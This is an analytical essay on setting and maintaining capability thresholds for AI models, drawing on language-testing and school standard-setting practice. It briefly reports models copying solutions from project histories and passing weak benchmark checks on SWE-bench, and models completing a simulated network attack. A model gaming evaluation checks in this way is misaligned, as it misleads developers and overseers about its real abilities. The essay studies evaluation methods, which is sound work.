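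An AI developer could also pool noisy judgements, but it has no year group whose percentages it could smooth. The share of models above a threshold depends on which models the developer counts, and a jump in that share may be exactly the change the threshold is meant to detect. The developer can instead pool several panels' judgements about the same threshold. If three panels read the same description and put the cut at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.7 on a common scale, the developer learns that the description is ambiguous before it has to classify a model that scores 2.4.

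## Using one set of levels across many subjects

Several panels may agree on a cut score for cyberattack without knowing whether it is as high as the one for biological weapons. Tests for neighbouring grades can share questions, but reading and mathematics tests can't, and neither can evaluation suites for hacking and laboratory work. Language teachers have nevertheless put many languages on one set of levels, and since 2023 several groups have tried to do something similar for AI abilities.

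### The European language framework

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages has six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced learners. Its level descriptors cover things a learner can do in any language, such as asking for directions or following a lecture.

Most of the original descriptors come from a Swiss national research project that Brian North, a specialist in language testing, ran with Günther Schneider between 1993 and 1996. They split existing scales of language ability into single statements, which teachers sorted and judged for clarity in workshops. Teachers then used questionnaires made from the best statements to rate their own learners, at first only for English and later also for French and German. Questionnaires for different levels shared some descriptors, which linked the questionnaires the way anchor tasks link tests.

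North analysed the ratings with a version of the one-parameter model that allows for strict and lenient teachers. For a yes-or-no judgement, it is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(learner's ability - descriptor's difficulty - teacher's severity)))

Suppose the learner's ability and the descriptor's difficulty are both 1.0. A strict teacher with a severity of 0.5 has a 38 per cent chance of saying yes, and a lenient one with a severity of -0.5 has a 62 per cent chance. If some teachers rate the same learners, the software can separate the effect of a strict teacher from that of a weak class.

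This put every descriptor on one scale of difficulty, which North then cut into levels. He wanted bands of roughly equal width, with the cuts in natural gaps between groups of descriptors. The bands are about one logit wide, and A2, B1 and B2 each cover two of them. If a learner just entering B2 has an even chance of meeting a descriptor, one just entering C1 has about an 88 per cent chance. The number of levels was a matter of convenience. Eaquals' *Revision and refinement of CEFR descriptors* offers a version with 11 levels, for schools whose students take short courses.

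The framework works across languages because its descriptors serve as anchors, since ordering a meal is much the same activity in French and in German. The pronunciation descriptors were an exception. They fitted poorly with the others for spoken English, and not at all once North added French and German. One problem was that they tended to describe the lack of an accent, which is not something a learner does. The project also produced no descriptors for mediation, or helping other people understand each other. North's *Developing CEFR Illustrative Descriptors of Aspects of Mediation* reports on a later project to write them.

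Other researchers repeated the exercise in *Replicating the validation of the CEFR illustrative descriptors*. After they removed extreme cases and teachers whose ratings didn't fit the model, the descriptors again formed a plausible scale. This is good evidence that teachers agree on which activities are harder. The evidence would be stronger if none of the teachers had known the framework, because a teacher who has learned that a statement belongs to B2 may rate learners accordingly.

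### Does B2 mean the same in every examination?

Exam boards place their own examinations on the scale of descriptors, following a manual from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the framework. A board trains a panel in the levels, compares the content of its examination with the descriptors, and runs an ordinary standard-setting meeting to set a cut score, such as the one for B2. It then looks for outside evidence that the cut is right. Cambridge English's *Studies in Language Testing volume 33* collects projects of this kind, including one for City & Guilds' Communicator examination and one for TestDaF, a German examination.

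Each project links one examination to the framework, so two boards can both follow the manual carefully and still set different standards for B2. ETS, which runs the TOEFL test of English, first put B2 at 87 points out of 120 and later lowered it to 72, so a score of 80, previously below B2, then counted as B2. The best check is to give the same people two examinations, as researchers in Flanders did with the speaking parts of two university entrance tests of Dutch. They found that B2 meant different things on the two tests, even though both sets of rating criteria came from the framework.

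The Council of Europe itself treats standard setting as a matter of scaling across languages and over time, and suggests using teachers' judgements to link languages. Another option is comparative judgement, in which judges look at two tasks and decide which is harder. According to Cambridge English's *Research Notes 63*, Jones used it to compare reading and writing tasks in French and English, and concluded that it might make trial testing unnecessary. The calculation is similar to the ones for school tests:

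P(task A judged harder) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(difficulty of A - difficulty of B)))

If 80 per cent of judges choose the French task as harder than the English one, it is 1.39 logits harder. The two tests need no shared questions, but the judges have to know both languages. Comparing hacking with virology would require judges who understand both, and few people do.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA school tests, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They have five levels in each of nine domains, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and at level 5 AI matches every aspect of the human ability.

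A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. The levels are ordered by difficulty for AI, and the rating in each domain is the highest level at which the best systems perform reliably. The experts used good tests where they existed. They had to rely more on their own judgement in domains such as creativity and social interaction, and at the upper levels generally.

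Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024. Some assessed the whole framework and others only single scales in their own field. A vision specialist can tell whether the vision levels are in a sensible order, but not whether level 3 in vision equals level 3 in language. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, which is one reason to doubt that the levels are equivalent.

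CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that language models reached level 3 in language, while AI reached only level 2 in robotics and in manipulating objects. These ratings show that AI had passed two of the four steps above level 1 in language and one of the four in each of the other two domains. They don't show that AI is a step further along in language than in the others. The OECD fixed the ratings in November 2024, so they are two years old. It planned a first update for the beginning of 2026.

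The OECD has since used the nine domains to compare AI with the requirements of different jobs. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that a smaller gap between the two means a job is more exposed to AI, but not necessarily that anyone will lose it. Suppose one job requires language ability one level above AI's, and another requires vision one level above AI's. Treating the two jobs as equally exposed assumes that the two steps are the same size, and nobody has checked this.

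### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" use people as the measuring stick. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a human. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions of it and drew up six principles that a good definition should satisfy. They then proposed a ladder that starts with no AI at level 0:

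| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The same levels apply to narrow and general systems, but a general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to receive that rating. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging overall, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple programming. They called their placements approximate because a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. They therefore illustrated the proposed levels with examples but did not test them.

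The same percentile can mean different things in different domains because the comparison group changes. Morris and colleagues compare an AI system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they leave out people who can't read or don't speak English. If half of all adults have a skill, the top half of that group is one adult in four, but if one adult in 1,000 has it, the top half is one in 2,000. Both top halves are rated Competent, although the second is 500 times rarer.

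*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, avoids this by proposing the same comparison group for every task, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI. This works well for common skills, but most skills relevant to capability thresholds are found in no more than one adult in 10,000. Even at that rate, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing nobody with the skill.

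### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts by rating how much each task demands of different abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for these ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven concern thinking skills such as attention and logical reasoning, and five concern kinds of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and its "volume", which grows with the time a competent person needs. Every scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the top rating in the first version is "5 or above".

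For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. After looking at data on education, Zhou and colleagues noticed a pattern, which they adopted as a rule of thumb for all the scales:

share of people who can do a task at level l = 1 / 10^(l - 1)

One person in 100 should be able to do a level 3 task, and one in 1,000 a level 4 task, whether the tasks test chemistry or attention. This gives each level the same definite meaning in every subject, which other researchers can check.

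The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each rubric, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good. They then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86. People and a model can therefore apply the rubrics consistently, although the human raters had helped write the paper. These results don't establish that the levels match across rubrics, because the raters applied each rubric separately.

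A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds on half the tasks, counting only those that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Unlike a score on the Epoch index, this score doesn't depend on how other models did.

The ratings also predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate a model's chance of success on each question from the question's 18 demand levels and how easy its answer was to guess. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and checked how often the program had given the higher chance to the question the model got right. Random guessing would do this 50 per cent of the time.

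| Questions to predict | Using demand levels | Using a language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Questions from new tasks | 81% | 79% |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

The advantage of demand levels grows as the questions become less familiar, as it should with a good general scale. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper gives 88 and 87 per cent for these models on familiar tasks, but those figures are the share of pairs in the right order, not the share of correct predictions.

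The program would predict just as well if the levels did not match across scales, because it finds useful dividing lines on each scale separately. For example, relabelling attention levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 5 and 40 would leave its predictions unchanged. Good predictions therefore show only that each scale puts tasks in a useful order.

The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust than the OECD's, in which experts assign the levels directly, but concedes that the OECD's is simpler and may suit policymakers. ADeLe can also be used to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. For example, one benchmark built from civil service examinations was meant to test logical reasoning but also made heavy demands on several other abilities. A developer could use the same check to find out whether a cyberattack suite mostly tests persistence on long tasks.

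### Are equal levels equally rare?

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested the rule of thumb in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They took questions from school tests such as PISA and from general reasoning tests, for which they knew how many people had answered correctly. Those people were not representative of the world population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how the whole population would do. They could then calculate how much rarer success becomes with each level. If the rule held, it would become ten times rarer on every scale.

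| Scale | Rarer per level | Rarer from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10 times | 100 times |
| Volume | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 times | about 290 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 times | 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 times | 26 times |
| Comprehension | about the same | about the same |

Level 3 is far more exceptional in volume than in knowledge, so a model that scores 3 in both is more impressive in volume.

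The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues tested the models on groups whose results they knew, giving them a subgroup's success rate and asking for the whole group's. On one set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that the whole group did as well as the subgroup. The models seem to have made things worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, where their estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. Nobody could check the estimates for the world population. Still, a range from 1 to 32 is hard to reconcile with one rule for every scale.

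Romero and colleagues suggest recalibrating the scales, which would at least make levels equally rare. Whether AI developers should want that is another matter.

### Four meanings of an equal level

Level 3 in two domains could be equivalent because the skills are equally rare among people, equally difficult for AI, or equally harmful, or because they need equally strong safeguards. The table compares four abilities using invented numbers. Expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the amount AI raises the chance of success, times the damage from one success. Safeguards are rated from 0 (none) to 3 (security that can stop a state from stealing the model).

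| Ability | People who can do it | AI success rate | Expected harm per year | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving olympiad geometry problems | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $0 | 0 |
| Breaking into a hospital network | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 1,000 × 0.05 × $10 million = $500 million | 3 |
| Growing a known pathogen | 1 in 2,000 | 40% | 10 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $10 billion | 2 |
| Writing scam messages | 1 in 10 | 95% | 1 million × 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 million | 1 |

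Each column gives a different order. Geometry has the highest level by rarity and the lowest by harm. The pathogen comes first by both difficulty and harm, but geometry ranks above scams by difficulty and below them by harm. The hospital network needs the strongest safeguards because, in this example, foreign states would want to steal a model that could break into it.

**Rarity** is the easiest of the four to measure, but it partly reflects what people choose to learn. Few adults outside Iceland speak Icelandic, but children in Iceland learn it. Rarity also stops working as a measure at the highest levels. Under ADeLe's rule, about eight people alive could do a level 10 task, and nobody could be expected to do a level 12 task. Zhou and colleagues already propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, because the best models they tested still succeeded on a fair share of level 5 questions.

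**Difficulty for AI** matters for forecasting progress, and the OECD orders its levels by it. But it changes with each generation of models, at different rates in different domains.

**Expected harm** best matches the purpose of capability thresholds, but it is the hardest to estimate. If one person every ten years tried to grow the pathogen, instead of ten a year, its expected harm would fall to $100 million and the hospital network would rank first. Nobody knows such numbers to within a factor of 100. Expected harm can also change when the model doesn't, for instance when hospitals improve their security. A developer could reduce this problem by sorting harms into very broad bands, such as millions, billions or trillions of dollars, and reviewing the bands separately from the thresholds.

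**Safeguards** are the most practical basis, because everyone at a company can see what a level requires. Google DeepMind recommends security on one scale for thresholds in different domains. But if "level 3" only means "needs level 3 security", no one can use the level to decide how much security a new ability needs, and someone still has to judge the danger first. Equally strong protections can also differ in kind, as those against misuse and sabotage do.

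For a developer deciding what to protect, broad bands of harm are probably the best way to compare domains, with safeguards chosen separately for each ability in a band. The developer has to choose the basis for comparison first. Judges comparing pairs of abilities would produce a neat common scale whether they decided which ability was harder or which was more harmful, but the two scales would put the abilities in different orders.

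### Levels of ability are not levels of danger

The OECD's indicators, the Levels of AGI and ADeLe all measure general ability rather than danger. A chess program that beats every human player is Superhuman in its field but endangers nobody. A model can also become dangerous well below the top levels. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training. A model might give that help while being worse than the median virologist, which would place it below Competent in a comparison with skilled adults.

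Danger can also depend on a combination of abilities. Morris and colleagues warn that a system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning may be dangerous. A high level in chemical engineering makes the system riskier, while a high level in ethical reasoning may make it safer, so adding the two levels would be misleading.

General levels can still help to explain a result on a dangerous task. Suppose a step in a weapons project demands level 4 knowledge of natural science and level 4 critical thinking, and a model has abilities of 4.6 and 2.9. It will probably fail because its critical thinking is too weak. The developer then knows that an improvement in critical thinking could matter more than further gains in scientific knowledge. This is more useful than a single low score on the whole task, which doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding.

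Such a prediction isn't reliable enough to justify releasing a model, because on new benchmarks the program put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues also left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, because they needed automatic grading, and many dangerous projects consist of such tasks. They lost a few more questions for which GPT-4o gave no usable rating, some of which OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged. A developer that wanted demand levels for biological weapons would need an annotator without those filters, and would have to guard that annotator as carefully as the models being tested.

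## Keeping levels constant when the test changes

AI developers have to replace their tests when the tests become too easy for new models or the answers leak, but each safety level must keep the same meaning. School testing programmes also replace tests, usually when the curriculum changes. They have four main ways to carry the old cut score over to the new test, and not all of them keep the old standard.

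### Four ways to replace a test

Suppose a state's reading test is worth 50 points, the cut score for "proficient" is 30, and 40 per cent of students reach it. The state then rewrites the test.

The state can equate the new version to the old one, using anchor questions as it would between grades to find the matching cut score. If the new version is slightly harder, an old score of 30 might match a new score of 28. Equating preserves the standard, so if students improve, more of them pass. It fails if the anchor questions have leaked or the curriculum has changed a lot.

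**Running both tests.** In a bridge study, the same students take both tests, or two random groups take one each. If 40 per cent reach the old cut of 30 and 40 per cent reach 27 on the new test, the new cut is 27. The tests don't need any questions in common, but the state has to pay for extra testing while the old test is still usable. The same share of students pass, but not always the same students, since a student who is good at poetry may pass only the test with more poems. The new cut can also be wrong if students don't try hard on the test that doesn't count.

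**Holding the percentages steady.** The state can set the first year's cut score so that 40 per cent of students pass, the same share as on the old test. This takes little work, and it protects students from losing out because their teachers don't know the new test yet. But the state needs good reason to think this year's students are about as able as last year's. If they read better, keeping the pass rate at 40 per cent hides the improvement and raises the standard.

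**Convening a new panel.** A new panel of judges needs only the new test and level descriptors, so this method can work even when the content has changed completely. But the judges' cut score will match the old standard only by chance, unless they also see where the old cut would fall. A new panel makes most sense when the state wants a new standard.

### Oklahoma's 2024 reset

Oklahoma chose to have a new panel set its cut scores. The state revised its English standards in 2021 and its mathematics standards in 2022, and the spring 2024 tests were the first to match them fully. The existing cut scores dated from 2017, when the state deliberately moved its proficient level close to NAEP's.

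Cognia's *2024 Oklahoma Standard Setting Report* (2024) describes how 66 panelists, mostly teachers, met for a week in June. Each of the six panels covered two grades and used item-descriptor matching over three rounds. Before the second round, the panelists saw benchmark cuts that specialists from Cognia and the state had worked out from the same questions. Facilitators told them to consider these benchmarks but not be influenced by them, which is hard to do. The panelists saw impact data only after their final round.

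A smaller group for each subject then discussed how much harder it was to be proficient in each grade than in the one below, and afterwards looked at the impact data. The English group agreed that fifth grade was harder than fourth, but under the panels' cuts 59 per cent of fifth-graders were proficient and only 47 per cent of fourth-graders. Cognia therefore raised the fifth-grade cut by 0.35 on the ability scale, which reduced the share to 46 per cent. The other changes to the proficient cuts were much smaller.

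The English group called sixth grade much harder partly because students reach puberty and start changing classrooms between lessons. Both may affect results, but they don't help decide what a proficient sixth-grader should know.

Cognia also applied the old cuts to the 2024 results. The table shows the share of students who scored proficient or better under each set of cuts. The students and their answers are the same in both cases, so the differences come entirely from the cuts.

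| Grade | English, old cuts | English, new cuts | Mathematics, old cuts | Mathematics, new cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.8% | 50.8% | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 47.2% | 33.7% | 39.8% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 45.9% | 27.8% | 37.3% |
| 6 | 24.9% | 39.1% | 24.7% | 34.3% |
| 7 | 20.0% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 17.5% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 24.4% |

The average increase was 20 percentage points in English and 7 in mathematics. The specialists' benchmarks were also more lenient than the old cuts in every grade for both subjects. In English, the panels set cuts even lower than the benchmarks in five of the six grades.

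### What the evaluators found

The state commission legally responsible for cut scores had approved the new cuts in July 2024. Its agency later hired outside experts to examine them. In *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues considered the workshop's methods acceptable but were more critical of the process surrounding it. Before the workshop, technical advisers had told the education department that a full reset might be unnecessary because the standards and descriptors had changed so little. The advisers suggested equating the old cuts to the new test or having a panel review them.

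The evaluators checked this advice by comparing the 2017 and 2024 descriptors for the proficient level. In English, they could compare grades 3 to 6, where 48 of the 52 expectations from 2017 had a match in 2024, one had become more demanding and three had no counterpart. In mathematics, 40 of 67 matched, 11 seemed easier, 8 seemed harder and 8 had no counterpart. The descriptors changed least in English, where proficiency rates rose most, so the new content is unlikely to explain most of that rise.

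Davis-Becker and colleagues found no stated policy goal for the reset. A department official told them the reset was meant to capture educators' opinions. They asked for the plan, each panelist's ratings and the advisers' comments on the results, but received none of these documents. Several people didn't reply to interview requests, and others said they had signed nondisclosure agreements.

Oklahoma's rates under the new cuts were within the range of its neighbours'. A state could also reasonably choose a more lenient standard than NAEP's, because NAEP's proficient level requires more than grade-level performance. But Oklahoma ended up with a more lenient standard without the commission ever deciding that it wanted one.

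The education department didn't announce the change, and the public learned of it from news reports in August. In May 2025, the commission voted unanimously to restore the old cuts (Martinez-Keel, 2025, *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore ‘truth and transparency’ to student testing*). Buckendahl told its members that they probably had less than half the information they needed when they approved the new ones. Oklahoma Voice reported that the share of third-graders who were proficient in reading then fell from 51 to 27 per cent. The 2024 share would have been 28 per cent under the old cuts, so the children's reading had hardly changed.

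The state could have avoided much of this confusion, because it already had tables for converting scores between the two scales. The Oklahoma State Department of Education's *2024 Report Card* explains that the department used converted scores to compare schools' 2023 and 2024 results. The Oklahoma Office of Educational Quality and Accountability's *FAQs* gives the example of a student who scored 298, 314 and 302 in successive years. She made small, steady gains, because 314 on the 2024 scale converts to 299 on the old one. Without the conversion, she seems to have gained 16 points and then lost 12.

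### A bridge study and comparable outcomes

NAEP continued a much longer trend when it revised its long-term test in 2004. The new version dropped outdated material and allowed accommodations such as extra time, so more students with disabilities could take part. NAEP gave the old version to one random group of students and the new version to another. Nine-year-olds averaged 219 in reading on the old version and 216 on the new.

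In 2008, nine-year-olds scored 220 on the new version. Without the bridge study, they would have appeared to gain one point since 2004, but the like-for-like gain was four points. NAEP still reports the trend, and *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) describes a rise in nine-year-olds' scores between 2022 and 2025.

England mostly holds percentages steady, with an allowance for stronger and weaker year groups. Its exams regulator, Ofqual, calls the policy "comparable outcomes". For A levels, statisticians group students by their earlier GCSE results and calculate:

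predicted share = sum over groups of (group's share of this year's students × group's past success rate)

Suppose a given grade has usually been reached by 20 per cent of students with weak GCSEs, 60 per cent of those with middling GCSEs and 95 per cent of those with strong ones. If this year's students divide 30, 40 and 30 per cent between these groups, the prediction is that 58.5 per cent will reach the grade. If they divide 25, 40 and 35 per cent instead, the prediction rises to about 62 per cent. In large subjects, exam boards have normally had to justify results more than about one percentage point from the prediction.

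Across the United Kingdom, the share of A-level entries with a grade A or better rose from about 18 per cent in 2000 to 27 per cent in 2010, around the time Ofqual adopted the policy. By 2019 it had fallen to about 25 per cent. It jumped to 45 per cent in 2021, when teachers decided the grades because the pandemic had stopped exams, and was back to 27 per cent in 2023.

The policy is good at stopping grade inflation, but it makes real improvement hard to see. If teaching gets better between GCSE and A level, the prediction doesn't change, and the boards tend to cancel the gain by raising the grade boundaries. Ofqual tackled the same problem at GCSE by introducing a separate reference test in 2017. Each year a sample of students from more than 300 schools takes it in English and mathematics. The questions stay secret and largely unchanged, so a rise in scores is evidence that students have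 improved.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

An AI test can lose its value much faster than a school test. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a problem from a real software project and runs hidden checks on its solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and rejected 68 per cent, mostly for vague instructions or unfair checks. The cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, had 500 tasks.

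GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench and 33 per cent on the new version. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures for the Medium level of autonomy in its first framework. If it had set a fixed cut score of 25 per cent for that level, the same model would have scored below the cut on the original version and above it on the new one.

By early 2026, the best models scored about 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59 per cent). A model that solved every task in the benchmark except those 82 would score 84 per cent, so the best models were close to the maximum they could reach fairly.

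Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of particular tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. Because flawed checks lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, no simple correction would recover a model's real ability.

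OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but it stopped being useful too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, found that 15 to 24 per cent were unsolvable.

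If every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent. Some broken tasks must therefore have passed models that hadn't fully solved them or already had the answer. Some checks were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

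### Why AI developers can't hold percentages steady

England can hold its percentages steady because one year's 18-year-olds are usually much like the last year's, but AI developers build each new model to be stronger than the one before. Suppose three of the ten models a developer tests this year reach a threshold. If the developer sets the cut on next year's suite so that three of ten new models reach it, it raises the threshold by however much the models improved.

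On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models gained about 0.55 a year. A threshold that started at GPT-4's level and kept pace with them would rise by about 1.1 in two years. That is slightly more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 would then be below the threshold.

Adjusting for earlier results, as England does, doesn't solve this problem. A developer could group models by the computing power used to train them, as statisticians group students by their GCSE results, and predict how many should reach the threshold. But training methods improve, so a given amount of computing power produces a more dangerous model each year. A developer who relied on the prediction would mistake this improvement for a fault in the test and adjust the cut score to cancel it out.

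### Models and tasks to keep as anchors

An AI developer can still run both suites on its old models, and the most useful models to keep are those just below and just above each threshold. If no model has reached a threshold, the developer can only compare the suites at lower levels and extrapolate, or use human experts.

The comparison is harder when a model's tools change. A model usually works inside software that lets it search files, run programs and retry after errors, and this software can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the software around it. The table gives invented scores for three stored models.

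| Stored model | Old suite, old tools | New suite, old tools | New suite, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 20% | 27% |
| B | 60% | 31% | 40% |
| C | 75% | 46% | 57% |

If the cut on the old suite is 60 per cent, it should be 31 per cent on the new one, because model B scores 60 per cent on the old suite and 31 per cent on the new one with the same tools. A developer that changed the suite and the tools together would see only the last column and set the cut at 40 per cent. A new system that scored 35 per cent would then fall below the threshold, although it is more capable than the system that first met it. The 9 points that model B gains from better tools are a real increase in capability, so the developer should not raise the cut to cancel them out.

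A company can store its retired models together with the software they ran in. Outsiders can store only open-weight models, which the public can download, but the best of these are some months behind the strongest models and may all be below the top threshold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran models going back to GPT-4o in one documented setup, after first checking that setup by reproducing scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Any comparison that mixes old and new results should include a check like this.

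A stored model can't have memorised tasks written after its training ended, but it may have memorised some of the old suite. If model B scored 60 per cent partly from memory, it was really below the old cut, and a new cut based on its score of 31 per cent would be too low. The developer would then apply stronger safeguards too early, which is safer than applying them too late.

Keeping anchor tasks secret helps prevent leaks, but it also makes bad tasks harder to spot. Outsiders could find faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public, and even OpenAI recommended the benchmark before discovering how many of its tasks were broken. A developer could let a few outside experts inspect its secret tasks and publish each task when retiring it. It should also replace only some anchors at a time, so that each suite shares tasks with the next.

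### Three reasons a level moves

A cut score can change because the test changed, because knowledge of the danger changed, or because the organisation wanted a different answer. All three can look the same in a table of results, which shows only a new cut score and some models or students at a different level.

When only the test has changed, the cut moves to keep the standard the same. Old models should keep their levels, except for a few near a cut that change because of measurement error. The Oklahoma State Department of Education's *Premature cut score release undermines Oklahoma's education* gave this kind of explanation for the state's reset, arguing that the revised standards had made new tests and a new standard-setting process necessary. But the old cuts could still be used on the new tests, and they gave very different results.

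New knowledge can justify moving a cut even if the test stays the same. Kansas lowered its cuts in 2025 after comparing ten years of test results with students' later success. The Kansas State Department of Education said that students rated Level 2 in reading had been performing at Level 3. The state board approved the change by seven votes to three, though the Kansas Policy Institute, an advocacy group, saw it as lowering standards. Publishing the data would let outsiders check the department's argument, but they could still disagree about how much success Level 3 should predict.

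For AI, new knowledge might come from a laboratory trial. Suppose a developer's cut is 70 per cent, and a trial shows that models scoring 55 per cent already help novices as much as the threshold describes. The developer should lower the cut to 55 per cent and move an old model that scored 60 per cent into the higher tier. Applying the new cut only to competitors' models, or only to future ones, would ignore what the trial showed about the developer's existing models.

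An organisation can have honest reasons for wanting a different answer. Oklahoma's commission restored the old cuts because it wanted a standard close to NAEP's, and it gave that reason publicly. A developer may likewise decide to accept more or less risk, and if it says so, outsiders can argue with the decision.

| Reason for the change | What should happen to old models' levels | What an outsider needs to see |
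|---|---|---|
| The test changed | They stay the same, apart from measurement error | The same models' results on both suites, with the same tools |
| Knowledge of the danger changed | They change wherever the new evidence applies | The evidence, its date, and old results under both cuts |
| The organisation wanted a different answer | They may change without new evidence | The stated goal, who decided, and any advice they rejected |

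In all three cases, the developer should set the new cut before it sees its next model's score. If it changes the cut afterwards, it should publish the model's level under both the old cut and the new one. It should also list the tasks it removed and report what the scores would have been with them. A developer that rewords a threshold, as Anthropic has done for automated research, should make the same comparison, because a clarification can also change which models qualify.

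Even a full record can't prove a motive. Oklahoma's superintendent said he had wanted the department not to influence the outcome, and the evaluators found no evidence that anyone had ordered higher pass rates. Lenient benchmarks and the lack of a policy goal could have produced the same cut scores without anyone intending to raise pass rates. The missing plan and ratings might have narrowed down the explanations.

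Developers have better reasons than a school system to keep parts of the record secret, since details of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. They can still show the full record to outside reviewers. Those reviewers need a right of access that overrides any nondisclosure agreement, because in Oklahoma such agreements kept witnesses from talking even to evaluators the state had hired.

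## A joint procedure for AI tiers and the objections to it

A developer may record every change to its thresholds but have set them in the wrong places initially. No published work appears to use school standard-setting methods to place AI capability thresholds. However, several groups have proposed parts of a joint procedure, and two experiments show how well experts handle its hardest part.

### Earlier proposals

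*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes ordered "zones" of dangerous capability that lead towards red lines, with tighter information security in each successive zone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) bases its tiers on what a system can do, how independently it acts, and how much damage is possible in the field where people use it. Its scale for independence has five levels, from systems that only answer prompts to systems that acquire resources or change their own deployment.

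*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the closest proposal to joint standard setting. It proposes minimum thresholds that every company would share and one way of measuring them. For cyberattack, the levels rise from multi-step attacks with human help, through independently finding new vulnerabilities, to breaking into well-defended targets without any help.

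A model reaches the proposal's lowest rung if it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. The lower end of a confidence interval must also be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. This requirement has no effect, because a single success puts the lower end of that interval above zero. One success is good evidence of the ability anyway, and the greater danger is failing to detect it. A model that completes the attack in 5 per cent of attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success.

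In April 2026, two companies' models reached this rung. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two runs out of ten, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result did not trigger any requirements under its policy.

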